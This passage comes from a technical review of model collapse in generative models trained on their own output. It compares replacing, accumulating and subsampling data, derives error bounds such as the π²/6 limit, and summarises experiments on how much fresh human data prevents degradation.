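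Evidence from larger language models is limited. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest nearly a hundred times the size of OPT-125M, but it uses only one to three training rounds and at most 50 percent synthetic data. This is closer to what a developer might do, but it does not test whether a 12-billion-parameter model would degrade over nine rounds of replacement.

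### Summaries, abstracts and stories

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured the variety of the output itself, because perplexity on human text does not directly measure variety. They used OPT-350M, a larger relative of OPT-125M, to summarize news articles, complete abstracts of computational linguistics papers and write stories from short prompts. For each task, they trained six models in a row under the replace regime, each starting from the same pretrained model.

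One of their measures is the share of three-word sequences in the output that are distinct. Another measures how much sentences differ in grammatical structure, and a third measures how much they differ in meaning. Higher values mean more variety on all three.

| Task and measure | Human text | Model 1 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: distinct three-word sequences | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| News: grammar | 3.17 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
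| News: meaning | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| Abstracts: distinct three-word sequences | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Abstracts: grammar | 4.52 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Abstracts: meaning | 40.4 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| Stories: distinct three-word sequences | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Stories: grammar | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Stories: meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

Wording became less varied in every task, while variety of meaning barely changed. Guo and colleagues also found that the sentences became less coherent, which makes the meaning scores less reassuring, because a text that jumps between unrelated subjects can score well. Common features of the genre came to dominate the abstracts. For example, papers in this field often link to their code, and after a few rounds the models filled abstracts with links that looked invented.

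Guo and colleagues conclude that variety declines fastest in the most creative task, story writing, but their figures support this for grammar and not for wording. Between the first and the sixth model, the share of distinct three-word sequences fell by 28 percent for news, 39 percent for abstracts and only 13 percent for stories. For stories, more than four fifths of the total loss occurred between the human text and the first model's output, before any model had trained on synthetic data.

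Output settings may explain part of this pattern. Guo and colleagues used a top-p threshold of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.3 for news, 0.5 and 0.5 for abstracts, and 0.9 and 0.7 for stories. With a threshold of 0.1, the model always picks its most likely word if that word has a probability of at least 10 percent, so the news summaries consisted mostly of the model's top choices. Guo and colleagues argue that such settings are not the deciding factor. But the task and the settings changed together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a creative task from the effect of looser settings.

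### Trading variety for quality in images

Image generators can also trade variety for quality, and Alemohammad and colleagues ran their replace experiments with and without this trade. They trained StyleGAN2 on the same 70,000 face photographs as in their accumulate experiment and a diffusion model on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Each later generation trained from scratch on as many synthetic pictures as there had been originals. To raise quality, they used guidance in the diffusion model and, in StyleGAN2, truncation, which draws faces from closer to the model's average.

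They measured quality by precision, roughly the share of synthetic pictures that resemble real ones, and diversity by recall, roughly the share of real pictures that resemble synthetic ones. With plain sampling, both declined over the generations. With guidance or truncation, precision rose, but recall fell faster than with plain sampling. The overall distance between the synthetic and real pictures increased in every case.

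With plain sampling, the ten kinds of digit drifted towards each other and were illegible by the tenth generation. The digits stayed legible with mild guidance, but the model eventually produced little more than one version of each, and recall fell to zero. A developer who checked only whether individual pictures looked good would have missed this loss of variety.

The faces from plain sampling also developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that it may be a fingerprint of the network's architecture. Drift cannot easily explain this pattern. Sampling can lose features of the photographs, but here the network seems to have added a feature, which later networks learned and amplified.

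To reduce the role of training problems, Alemohammad and colleagues also tested a normalizing flow, which is easier to train, on 10,000 points from a simple curved distribution in two dimensions. The model still lost the tails of the distribution within 16 generations, and lost them faster when they sampled from closer to the centre. So the loss of variety does not depend on using a particular image generator, although the visible symptoms do.

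### From new images to copies

A model can lose variety even while its output still covers a wide range. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models in a replace loop that began with 32,768 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They measured the average distance between each generated picture and the most similar picture in that model's training set. Early generations produced new pictures, but the distance then shrank almost exponentially, and after several rounds the models could only reproduce their training pictures. Larger training sets delayed this change, and a model trained on only 1,024 pictures copied them from the start.

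Shi and colleagues attribute the change to falling entropy, which here means that the training pictures bunched into many tight clusters. The clusters were still spread across much of the original range, so overall variance was a poor predictor of copying. The training set's entropy predicted copying much better, and had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance measure.

However, this correlation results partly from how the two quantities were measured. Shi and colleagues estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring training pictures, and copying from the distances between generated and training pictures. If a training set consists of tight clusters, any generated picture that falls within a cluster will be close to a training picture, whether or not the model copied it. The side-by-side comparisons of generated pictures and their nearest neighbours are more direct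 evidence of copying. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for why entropy falls, but list limited data, training errors and sampling errors as possible causes.

Guidance made the problem worse. In a separate test with handwritten digits, even modest guidance soon made the pictures of each digit nearly identical, though they were clearer at first.

### Best guesses and faithful samples

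In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) explain why a model's best guesses are riskier as training data than its sampled answers. They consider a model that labels new photographs, some of which end up in later training sets. Suppose a set of photographs shows women who work in healthcare. Two thirds are nurses, one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that gives its best guess labels every new photograph "nurse", so the share of nurses in the training data rises. A model that samples its answers labels each photograph "nurse" with a probability of two thirds, so the share stays the same on average.

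They turned this into a bound on how far a bias can grow. Suppose that in each round people label m new examples and the model labels k more, and that all the earlier data stay in the training set. Let δ be the largest gap between the bias in a model's output and the bias in its training data, and let B be the excess bias at which the model settles. The human labels add no excess bias, so the excess in the training set settles at B · k/(m + k). The model adds at most δ to this, which gives

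B ≤ B · k/(m + k) + δ, and therefore B ≤ δ · (m + k)/m.

If the model labels 80 percent of the new examples, the bias can grow to at most five times δ, however long the loop runs. If it labels half, the limit is twice δ. A model that samples faithfully has a small δ, so the total bias stays small. The limit applies only to the average of one chosen statistic, such as the share of nurses, so a rare job title could still disappear through drift. It also assumes a steady supply of new human labels, without which the limit becomes infinite.

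In the experiments, models with a small initial gap stayed stable. An image classifier trained on a collection in which half of the pictures showed dogs raised its share of dog labels by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, although the model supplied 80 percent of the new labels. A classifier that fits its training data almost perfectly can behave like a sampler even when it always gives its best guess, as this one did, because slight differences between similar pictures lead to different labels in about the original proportions.

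A model with a large initial gap became much more biased. Taori and Hashimoto trained it to label people's activities and gender in photographs, and looked at activities for which about 70 percent of the human labels were "female". The first model already gave that label 90 percent of the time, and this rose to 97 percent after 16 rounds. For activities with mostly "male" labels, the bias toward "male" grew.

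Their language experiment compared output settings. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to complete sentences from web pages, and the model generated 80 percent of the new completions in each round. They counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average number per completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with top-p sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The increase under beam search exceeded the predicted limit, but this does not contradict the theorem, because they had estimated δ from the first model alone, which can make the estimate too small.

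Top-p sampling did not fully reproduce the human data either. An automatic classifier labeled about 23 percent of the human completions as toxic, but only 14.5 percent of the first model's. That share stayed at 14.5 percent with top-p sampling and fell to 11.5 percent with beam search. The bias made the text less offensive but moved it further from the human data.

Taori and Hashimoto then tested their explanation by making beam search behave more like sampling. They trained the model for five times as many epochs, so that it overfitted and came closer to reproducing its training data. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, close to the level for top-p sampling. The result supports their account of what keeps a loop stable, but overfitting is not a practical remedy, because it raised the model's perplexity on human test text from 32 to 599.

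## What changes when old data are kept

The main reply to the alarm about model collapse is that nobody deletes the web between one model and the next, and developers train on ever larger collections. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite Meta's Llama language models, which were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in the first version, 2 trillion in the second and 15 trillion in the third. They compared the replace and accumulate regimes mathematically and in experiments.

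### A regression that learns from its own labels

The mathematical comparison uses linear regression, which predicts a number y as a weighted sum of d inputs. In the human data, y = x · w* + noise, where x is the list of inputs, w* is the list of true weights, and the noise has variance σ².

1. Take T human examples and estimate the weights by least squares.
2. Keep the T lists of inputs, but give each one a new label, which is the model's prediction plus new random noise of variance σ².
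3. Fit the next model. Under replace, it learns from the newest labels only. Under accumulate, it learns from all the labels so far, including the human ones.
4. Go back to step 2.

Test error here means the average squared error on new human examples, minus the σ² that even the true weights could not avoid. For independent Gaussian inputs, the first model's test error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). It rises with the number of weights and falls with the number of examples. The test error of the nth model is

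replace: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n

accumulate: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already proved the replace formula, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues adapted the argument to accumulation. The sum in the accumulation formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the test error stays below 1.645 times that of the first model, however long the loop runs.

When new data replace the old, each model has all of its predecessor's error plus a new, independent error of the same average size. The average squares of independent errors add up, so the average squared error after n rounds is n times that after one round.

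Under accumulate, the new labels in round i are one of i equally large batches. All the batches share the same inputs, so the fit to the whole set is simply the average of the fits to each batch. The earlier batches average out to the previous model, ŵᵢ₋₁, while the newest batch gives that model plus a new error eᵢ. The average over all i batches is

ŵᵢ = ŵᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ / i.

The new error moves the model by only 1/i of its size, and squaring this gives the 1/i² in the formula.

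The same equation shows that accumulation dilutes new noise but never corrects the first model's error, which comes from the finite human sample. Each new batch of labels reproduces that error, so it keeps its full weight in every later model.

### A worked example

Suppose d = 100 and T = 1,101, so the common factor is 0.1σ². After ten rounds, the test error is 1.0σ² if new data replace the old and about 0.155σ² if the data accumulate.

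Part of this gap could come from the size of the training set, since the tenth model has ten times as many examples when data accumulate. To check this, we can use training sets of the same size that contain only synthetic data. In round i, the latest model labels i · T examples, and the next model trains on these alone. Averaging over i times as many labels divides the new squared error by i rather than i², so the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of n.

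| Model | Replace | Growing, purely synthetic | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1σ² | 0.1σ² | 0.1σ² |
| 2nd | 0.2σ² | 0.15σ² | 0.125σ² |
| 10th | 1.0σ² | 0.29σ² | 0.155σ² |
| 100th | 10σ² | 0.52σ² | 0.163σ² |
| 1,000th | 100σ² | 0.75σ² | 0.164σ² |

In the last two columns, the tenth model trains on 11,010 examples, but under accumulate only 1,101 of the labels are new, so that round adds less noise. Most of the benefit over replace comes from the larger training set, and keeping the old data then roughly halves the remaining error. The error in the middle column has no ceiling, but it grows so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach the level that replace reaches in ten.

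### Stories, molecules and faces

For their language experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small GPT-2 and Llama 2 models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so the "real" data in this test were also synthetic. Each model made one pass through its training set and then generated a new set as large as TinyStories. The table gives the test loss (test error per token). The sampling temperature was 1.0 except where noted.

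| Model | 1st | 4th, accumulate | 4th, replace | 10th, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

When new data replaced the old in each round, every model got worse, and much more sharply at the low temperature. The small GPT-2's perplexity rose from about 6 to 18 at a temperature of 1.0, and to about 19,000 at 0.3. By the eighth round, the largest Llama model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the small GPT-2 was trained on a growing but purely synthetic dataset, its loss in the fourth round was 2.18, between the results for replacing and accumulating data.

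Under accumulate, the loss fell below that of the first model, which cannot happen under the regression formula. This is probably because the first models had not finished learning. A model that makes one pass through four batches takes four times as many training steps as a model with one batch. In a side experiment with a fifth of the stories, making three passes through the original data lowered the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99. Accumulating data until the fourth round, with one pass per model, lowered the loss only to 2.28. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic stories taught the models anything new.

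The second experiment used a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules, starting with 40,000 training examples. Over eight rounds, test loss stayed about level when each round's synthetic data were added to the earlier data. When the synthetic data replaced the earlier data, test loss jumped in the first synthetic round and then rose little further, unlike the steady rise in the regression formula.

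The third experiment fits least well with the claim that accumulation avoids collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of faces. An autoencoder compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from that list. It can also generate new faces from random lists. When each round's generated faces replaced the earlier data, the models ended up producing a single kind of face. With accumulated data, test error still rose from round to round, though much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer appeared.

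The model trained on accumulated data could still reconstruct glasses and hats from photographs that showed them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suspect that these details had shrunk to a small region of the space from which the model draws new faces. If so, the model retained the details but seldom included them in the faces it generated.

In an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues, image quality fell quickly even though old data were kept. Each round added twice as much synthetic data as had already accumulated, so the newest batch always made up two thirds of the training set. The regression result relies on that share shrinking as 1/i.

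In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. In one, they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of instruction-following. Test error rose when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to that data. The largest Gemma 2 model has more than 200 times as many parameters as any model in the TinyStories experiment.

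Another setting was the Gaussian loop, whose variance goes to zero under replace. Kazdan and colleagues proved that under accumulate the expected variance instead settles at

σ₀² · sin(π/√n) / (π/√n),

where n is the number of examples per round and the variance estimate divides by the number of examples. For n = 100, this is 98.4 percent of the original variance. The expected squared error of the mean settles at the remaining 1.6 percent of σ₀², compared with 1 percent for the first model, so the ratio is again close to π²/6.

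### How general the bound is

In *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, Dey and Donoho (2024) proved that the bound extends beyond linear regression to a broad class of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. With large samples, the estimation errors of these models behave like those of a Gaussian model, so the same sums appear.

Efficiency here means the share of the human data that would give the same accuracy without any synthetic rounds. When each round's synthetic data are added to the old data, efficiency never falls below 6/π², or about 61 percent, so a developer who starts with 1,000 human examples does at least as well as one who trains once on about 608 of them. When each round's data replace the old data, efficiency after n rounds is 1/n, so the tenth model is as good as one trained on 100 human examples.

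Dey and Donoho suggest that the result is relevant to neural networks because the last layer of a typical language model or image classifier is a kind of logistic regression. But their proof assumes that the inputs to this layer keep the same known distribution in every round, whereas a language model trained from scratch each round learns them again. The proof also fixes the number of rounds before letting the sample size grow without limit, so it doesn't cover a loop in which the human share of the data shrinks towards zero.

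Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, closed this second gap. They studied maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. Under certain conditions, the error stays proportional to 1/√n with high probability, where n is the number of examples per round, even as the share of human data approaches zero. For this to hold, n only has to grow with roughly the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The constants depend on the model, so a developer cannot work out from the theorem alone how many examples are enough.

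The conditions matter more than the rate. Small changes in the parameters must cause only small changes in the probabilities, and every change in the parameters must have a detectable effect on the data. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy such conditions, at least approximately. It is doubtful that they satisfy the second condition, because large networks usually have many combinations of parameters that produce nearly the same output.

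They also constructed a case in which accumulation fails at once. The human data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model family lets a model fit the n human examples slightly better by also giving a tiny probability, on the order of 1/n, to values between 2 and 3. The first model does this and is still almost perfect. But when it generates n new examples, there is about a one in five chance that at least one lands between 2 and 3. The family also allows an extremely narrow spike in that region, and the second model can make the stray example enormously probable by placing the spike on it. This badly distorts the rest of the distribution, even though half of the training set is still human.

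This family has to be designed for a particular n. In a second construction, a single family fails for every n, after a number of rounds that can grow arbitrarily slowly with n. If it grows like log log n, for example, it is only about 3.5 for a quadrillion examples. Barzilai and Shamir acknowledge that both constructions are artificial. Both rely on models that change abruptly when a parameter changes slightly, and the researchers think similar failures are unlikely without such jumps. Still, the constructions disprove the claim that keeping all the data prevents collapse whenever a model can learn well from human data.

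### Training on a sample of the pool

When all old data are kept, the hundredth model has to train on a hundred times as much data as the first, which takes far more compute. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested accumulate-subsample, a variant that trains each model on a fixed-size random sample of the accumulated data. They tested it on Gaussians, density estimation, linear regression, fine-tuning of language models, and training from scratch on TinyStories. In all five settings, test error was higher than with full accumulation but lower than when new data replaced the old, and it usually levelled off.

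Dey and Donoho simulated the same variant for 100 rounds and could not tell whether the error had converged or was still growing very slowly. For a simple average and large samples, a short calculation shows that the error converges. Drawing the sample adds an error about as large as the first model's. This added error affects the current model in full, but it enters the pool only through one new batch, so its weight there is about 1/i, like that of the other new noise. Adding up the squared terms gives a limit of about 2.9 times the first model's error, compared with 1.645 times for full accumulation.

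Rare events are more likely to be lost in the variant where each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the pool. After 100 rounds, a training set of 1,000 examples contains ten human ones on average. A fact that appears once in the human data and has not been repeated by any model stays in the pool, but has only a 1 percent chance of being in the next training set.

### Errors that repeat in every round

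The π²/6 bound depends on each round's error being independent of the others, so that errors partly cancel. If every batch of synthetic labels is instead off by the same amount b, round i under accumulate shifts the model by b/i, always in the same direction. These shifts add up without limit, though far more slowly than under replace. The thousandth model is off by about 6.5b under accumulate, compared with 999b under replace.

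Kazdan and colleagues found an example of this in kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every data point and adds the curves together. To generate a new point, the model picks an old one at random and adds an offset with variance h², where h is the width of the curves. Every model therefore spreads the data out a little. If the original variance is 1 and h is 0.5, the hundredth model has a variance of 26 under replace and 2.3 under accumulate. Kazdan and colleagues proved that if h stays fixed, test error eventually diverges in both regimes. Under accumulate, the variance stays finite if h shrinks fast enough as the data grow, and statisticians usually choose h that way.

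In some runs, accumulating data lowered the test error for a while. When the curves were too narrow at first, the extra spread filled gaps between the original points. A systematic error can therefore help as long as it happens to offset an existing one.

Systematic error also affects how fast a purely synthetic training set must grow to prevent collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows that when estimating the mean of a Gaussian, growth slightly faster than linear is enough, such as t^1.1 examples in round t. If the estimate also has a bias that always points in the same direction and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, the paper shows that the set must grow faster than t². With slower growth, the estimate is certain to drift away from the true mean. No rate of growth helps if the bias does not shrink with sample size, as when sampling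 at a low temperature.

Even without bias, making each new dataset larger is an inefficient substitute for keeping old data. To match the error of accumulation in the regression example, a purely synthetic loop needs i² · T new examples in round i. In the tenth round, that is 110,100 new examples, while accumulation needs 1,101 new examples and the 9,909 already stored.

A small experiment suggests that growing the training set protects real language models less than the regression formula predicts. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, trained a GPT-2-style model on 1,000 film plots from Wikipedia. When each later model trained only on synthetic plots, perplexity on human plots rose sharply, even though the number of plots grew in proportion to the round number. When they kept the earlier data as well, perplexity rose only slightly.

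### Why more rounds bring no improvement

The models may not approach the truth even if their error is bounded. Bakshi and Chakraborty proved this for a simple language model that learns next-word probabilities. When data accumulate, the error settles above that of the first model if the synthetic batches grow, and eventually increases with every round if their size is fixed.

Synthetic data depend on the human distribution only through the original sample, so they add no information about that distribution. For any method that learns from the synthetic data, there is another that uses only the original sample and does at least as well on average. This second method can simulate the synthetic data many times, apply the first method to each simulated dataset, and average the results, which removes the random variation that comes from generating the data.

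The theorem compares the best available methods, so a method that has used its data poorly could still improve. For example, a model whose training was stopped too early can still benefit from more steps on synthetic text, as the TinyStories models probably did. But no method can get past the limit of the original sample without outside information, such as new human data in later rounds.

### What happens to rare events

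With plain sampling, accumulating data protects rare events well. In the weather diary example, the original record of hail stays in the training set. There is about a 6 percent chance that none of the next nine diaries includes hail, in which case the tenth model still gives it a probability of 0.1 percent, down from 1 percent. If each new diary replaced the previous one, hail would most likely be gone by then.

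The protection is weaker when the output settings cut off the tail. In the earlier example, the model that completes "Our pet is a" gives snakes a probability of 2 percent. With a top-p threshold of 0.95, no synthetic batch contains a snake, so all the snakes in the pool come from the human data. They make up 0.2 percent of the tenth model's training data and 0.002 percent of the thousandth's, even if every model learns its training set perfectly.

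Perplexity on human text rises only slightly as this happens. It is about 3 percent higher for the tenth model than for the first, and 13 percent higher for the thousandth, by which point snakes have become a thousand times less likely. In this example the average error grows without limit even though all the old data are kept, but it grows so slowly that a developer who plotted it over ten or twenty rounds could easily think it had leveled off.

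## How much fresh human data stops the decline

A training loop that keeps its old data can stay close to its first model, but it needs new information to improve on that model. Fresh human data supply that information and correct errors that earlier models passed on. In simple cases, one can calculate how strong the correction is.

### A pull toward the truth

Suppose a model estimates the mean daily temperature in a town, and the developer knows the variance σ². In each round the model trains on a new batch of n examples, which the developer then discards. The previous model generates a fraction α of the batch, and the rest are new measurements, which count as human data.

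If the previous model's mean was 10 degrees too high, the synthetic examples are also 10 degrees too high on average, while the new measurements are right on average. The whole batch is therefore about 10α degrees too high. Because the batch is a finite sample, it also adds a new error with variance σ²/n. If V is the expected squared error, each round changes it to α²V + σ²/n, and in the long run it settles at

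V = σ²/(n(1 − α²)).

A batch with no synthetic examples would have an error of σ²/n. The long-run error is 1.33 times as large when the synthetic share α is 0.5, 5.3 times when it is 0.9 and 50 times when it is 0.99. When α is 1, the error grows without limit because there is no human data to correct the old errors.

Fresh human data pull the model back toward the truth. Even a small amount keeps the error finite, but it corrects old errors slowly. An old error halves in one round for α = 0.5, in about seven rounds for α = 0.9 and in 69 for α = 0.99.

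If the batch contains h = (1 − α)n human examples, the same formula becomes V = σ²/(h(1 + α)). The loop is therefore as accurate as a model trained once on h(1 + α) human examples, which is more than h but less than 2h, however many synthetic examples the batch contains. The synthetic examples help a little because the developer has thrown away the earlier measurements, and the previous model is the only remaining record of them.

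This benefit disappears if the model's output is biased. If every synthetic batch is off by an extra b in the same direction, the long-run mean is off by bα/(1 − α), which is b for α = 0.5, 9b for α = 0.9 and 99b for α = 0.99. Larger batches do not reduce this error. Alemohammad and colleagues found in experiments that when every round included fresh human data, a modest amount of synthetic data improved the final model, but more than a critical amount made it worse. Bias may explain this result, which He, Xu and Cheng (2025) set out to analyse in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*.

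Bakshi and Chakraborty derived almost the same formula for a language model that learns next-word probabilities. With a fixed batch size, the error never falls below a certain level, but it goes to zero if the batches keep growing and the share of human data stays above some minimum.

Fresh data also make the loss of a rare category reversible. Suppose ten of the 100 entries in each new weather diary are human. If hail has disappeared from the model, it still has about a 10 percent chance of returning in the next diary, because each human entry has a 1 percent chance of being "hail".

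### The same pull in diffusion models

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) found the same restoring force in diffusion models, a more realistic kind of generator. It measured the gap between the model and the human distribution by the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared relative difference between the two probability densities. If a model produces some kind of picture 50 percent too often, a training set with synthetic fraction α contains it only 50α percent too often. Mixing in fresh data therefore multiplies the divergence by α², as in the temperature example.

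Training then adds a new error. If these errors are small and their sum over all rounds is finite, the divergence is roughly a discounted sum of past errors, up to constant factors and a fixed bias term. With α = 0.9, an error from ten rounds ago keeps about 12 percent of its original weight, but with α = 0.5 it keeps only about a millionth. If the training error instead stays above some positive minimum in every round, the divergence can't shrink to zero, however long the loop runs.

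In an experiment with a ten-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, a model that received 90 percent fresh data stayed stable for 20 rounds. With 10 percent fresh data, its output gradually spread out beyond the original clusters instead of narrowing.

The theory covers only small errors, and Khelifa and colleagues note that the number of examples needed to keep errors small may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They expect images to need fewer examples than this implies, because images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests.

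### One outside example per round

The most widely publicized claim about fresh data is that a single example is enough. It comes from *Lost in Retraining*, a 2025 preprint by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi that *Physical Review Letters* published in 2026 with Di Sarra as a fourth author. The paper covers exponential families, a class of distributions that includes Gaussians and simple word counts. In each round, the model trains on M examples of its own output and m examples from an outside source.

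With no outside examples, standard training by maximum likelihood always ends in collapse. With outside examples, the parameters θ can settle into a stable pattern of random variation, in which the probability of θ is proportional to

exp(−2m · D(q‖θ)),

where D(q‖θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ fits the outside source q. M does not appear in the formula, so a single outside example can prevent collapse even if the model also trains on a million of its own.

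This guarantees little, because the formula also implies that the parameters vary about as much as estimates from 2m human examples would. With one outside example per round, the model is only about as accurate as an estimate from two human examples. The temperature calculation gives the same answer, because h(1 + α) approaches 2h when almost the whole batch is synthetic.

If one entry in each 100-entry weather diary is human, Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula implies that the chance that two random entries differ settles, on average, at about two thirds of its human value. Common weather therefore stays varied, but by a rough calculation hail appears in only about 10 percent of diaries, compared with 63 percent of fully human ones.

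The correction is also extremely slow. With a million synthetic examples for each human one, an old error takes almost 700,000 rounds of retraining to halve. The result describes the limit of endless rounds, but developers can't use it to set a minimum share of human data for the next few models.

The effect of one outside data point depends on the details of the model and on the outside source, according to the paper behind King's College London's press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026). The press release said that one such point was enough to prevent collapse "in all cases". A diary whose one outside entry always reads "sun" is a simple counterexample, because it still ends up with only "sun" entries.

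Jangjoo and colleagues also found that collapse can sometimes be prevented without outside data, by building prior assumptions about the parameters into the training. This worked for a simple model of a magnet but not for a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, whose mean still went to zero under the prior they tried. Adding one outside example per round did prevent collapse for the Poisson distribution.

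Marsili has suggested that the same mathematics could describe word of mouth and the transmission of culture, Foffano reports in *Lost in Retraining*, an article from Marsili's physics institute. It is still unclear whether it describes large neural networks. According to King's College London, the team saw similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hopes to test larger ones.

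### Reusing the original human data

Some researchers dispute whether the human data have to be new at all. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a loop that reuses the original human data in every round and adds output only from the latest model, with r synthetic examples for each human one. They proved that the model returns to the best parameters in its family if it starts close enough to them and if

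r · (1 + Lε/c) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the best model in the family and the human distribution, c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from the best ones, and L limits how much this sharpness varies between examples. If the family can match the human distribution exactly, ε is zero and the condition is r < 1/2, which means that less than a third of the training set may be synthetic.

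The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With unlimited data, which the theorem assumes, each round of the temperature example multiplies the old error by α, so the error goes to zero for any α below one, not just below one third. The proof uses a cautious estimate of this multiplier, r/(1 − r), whereas the exact value in the example is r/(1 + r). Bertrand and colleagues showed only that some human data are necessary, and left open whether models in general need a similar condition.

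A second theorem shows that, with finite data, the parameters probably stay near the best ones, and get closer as the dataset grows. This is weaker than the convergence in the first theorem.

Bertrand and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned diffusion models on a mix of original and generated pictures. On the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, training stayed stable even when half of the data were synthetic (r = 1). On 70,000 photographs of faces, it was stable only for r below 0.5. Models trained only on synthetic pictures always diverged. The CIFAR-10 result again suggests that the theoretical condition is stricter than necessary, although training on faces happened to become unstable close to the theoretical limit.

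Bertrand and colleagues concluded that a loop can be stable without fresh data, and acknowledged that this conflicts with Alemohammad and colleagues' conclusion. Much of the conflict comes from different set-ups. Bertrand and colleagues discarded old synthetic pictures, so the human share stayed constant, and they started each model from the previous one. In Alemohammad and colleagues' face experiment, synthetic pictures accumulated, so the human share kept falling. The 10 percent of original data in the *Nature* experiment was also reused, so that experiment doesn't show what fresh data would have done.

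### Unlabelled data in a growing pool

A developer who scrapes the web again usually keeps the old pages and cannot reliably tell which of the new ones a model wrote. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analysed this case for Gaussians in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. In their setup, each round adds a batch of fresh human and synthetic examples to the pool, and the next model estimates the mean and covariance from the whole pool, treating all examples alike.

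The old pool and the new synthetic examples both carry the current model's error. Only the fresh human examples are free of it. Suppose the new batch makes up a fraction g of the enlarged pool and a fraction 1 − α of the batch is human. The fresh human data then make up (1 − α)g of the pool, and the old error shrinks by that fraction on average. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when these fractions add up to infinity over all rounds:

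Σ (1 − αₜ) · gₜ = ∞.

If every batch has the same size, gₜ is roughly 1/t. Any fixed human share, even 1 percent, is then enough, because 0.01 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) is infinite. The human share can also fall toward zero, as long as it falls slowly. A share of 1/ln t is enough, but 1/√t falls too fast.

The case of 1/√t is surprising because the total amount of fresh human data still grows without limit, reaching about 200 batches' worth after 10,000 rounds. Someone who could pick out the human examples would eventually find the true mean, but a model trained on all the data alike never does.

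In this case, keeping the old pool contributes to the problem because it preserves old errors, and each new batch influences the pool less than the one before. Bakshi and Chakraborty showed that a share of 1/√t is enough if each batch replaces the last one and batch sizes grow like t².

### Why one half is a threshold

Even when convergence is certain, it may be far too slow to be useful. If the synthetic fraction α is fixed and the batches are equal in size, the old error shrinks by a fraction of about (1 − α)/t in round t. After many rounds, its square is proportional to 1/t^(2(1−α)), while the square of the sampling noise is proportional to 1/t. When α is below one half, the old error fades faster than the noise, and the overall rate is the same as for purely human data. When α is above one half, the old error fades more slowly than the noise and determines the overall rate.

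To halve the expected squared error, a purely human pool has to double in size. A pool has to grow fourfold at α = 0.75, 32-fold at α = 0.9, and about 10¹⁵-fold at α = 0.99. Turgeman and Tirer proved this rate for the mean, and in their simulations the covariance followed the same pattern.

The error can also rise before it falls. In a simulation that started with 20 human examples and added ten examples per round, the error first rose by 25 percent for α = 0.9 and by 62 percent for α = 0.99. For α = 0.9, it peaked within the first ten rounds. A short experiment could therefore show a model getting steadily worse in a loop that would eventually converge to the truth.

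Turgeman and Tirer also calculated how much a perfect detector of synthetic data would help. Removing synthetic examples improves accuracy by at most a constant factor when they are a minority of each batch, but the benefit keeps growing with the size of the pool when they are a majority. For α between 0.9 and 0.95 and a pool of a million examples, removing them would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

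All of these calculations assume that synthetic data improve along with the model that produces them. The assumption does not hold in "strong model collapse", where synthetic data of fixed quality limit the gains from more data.

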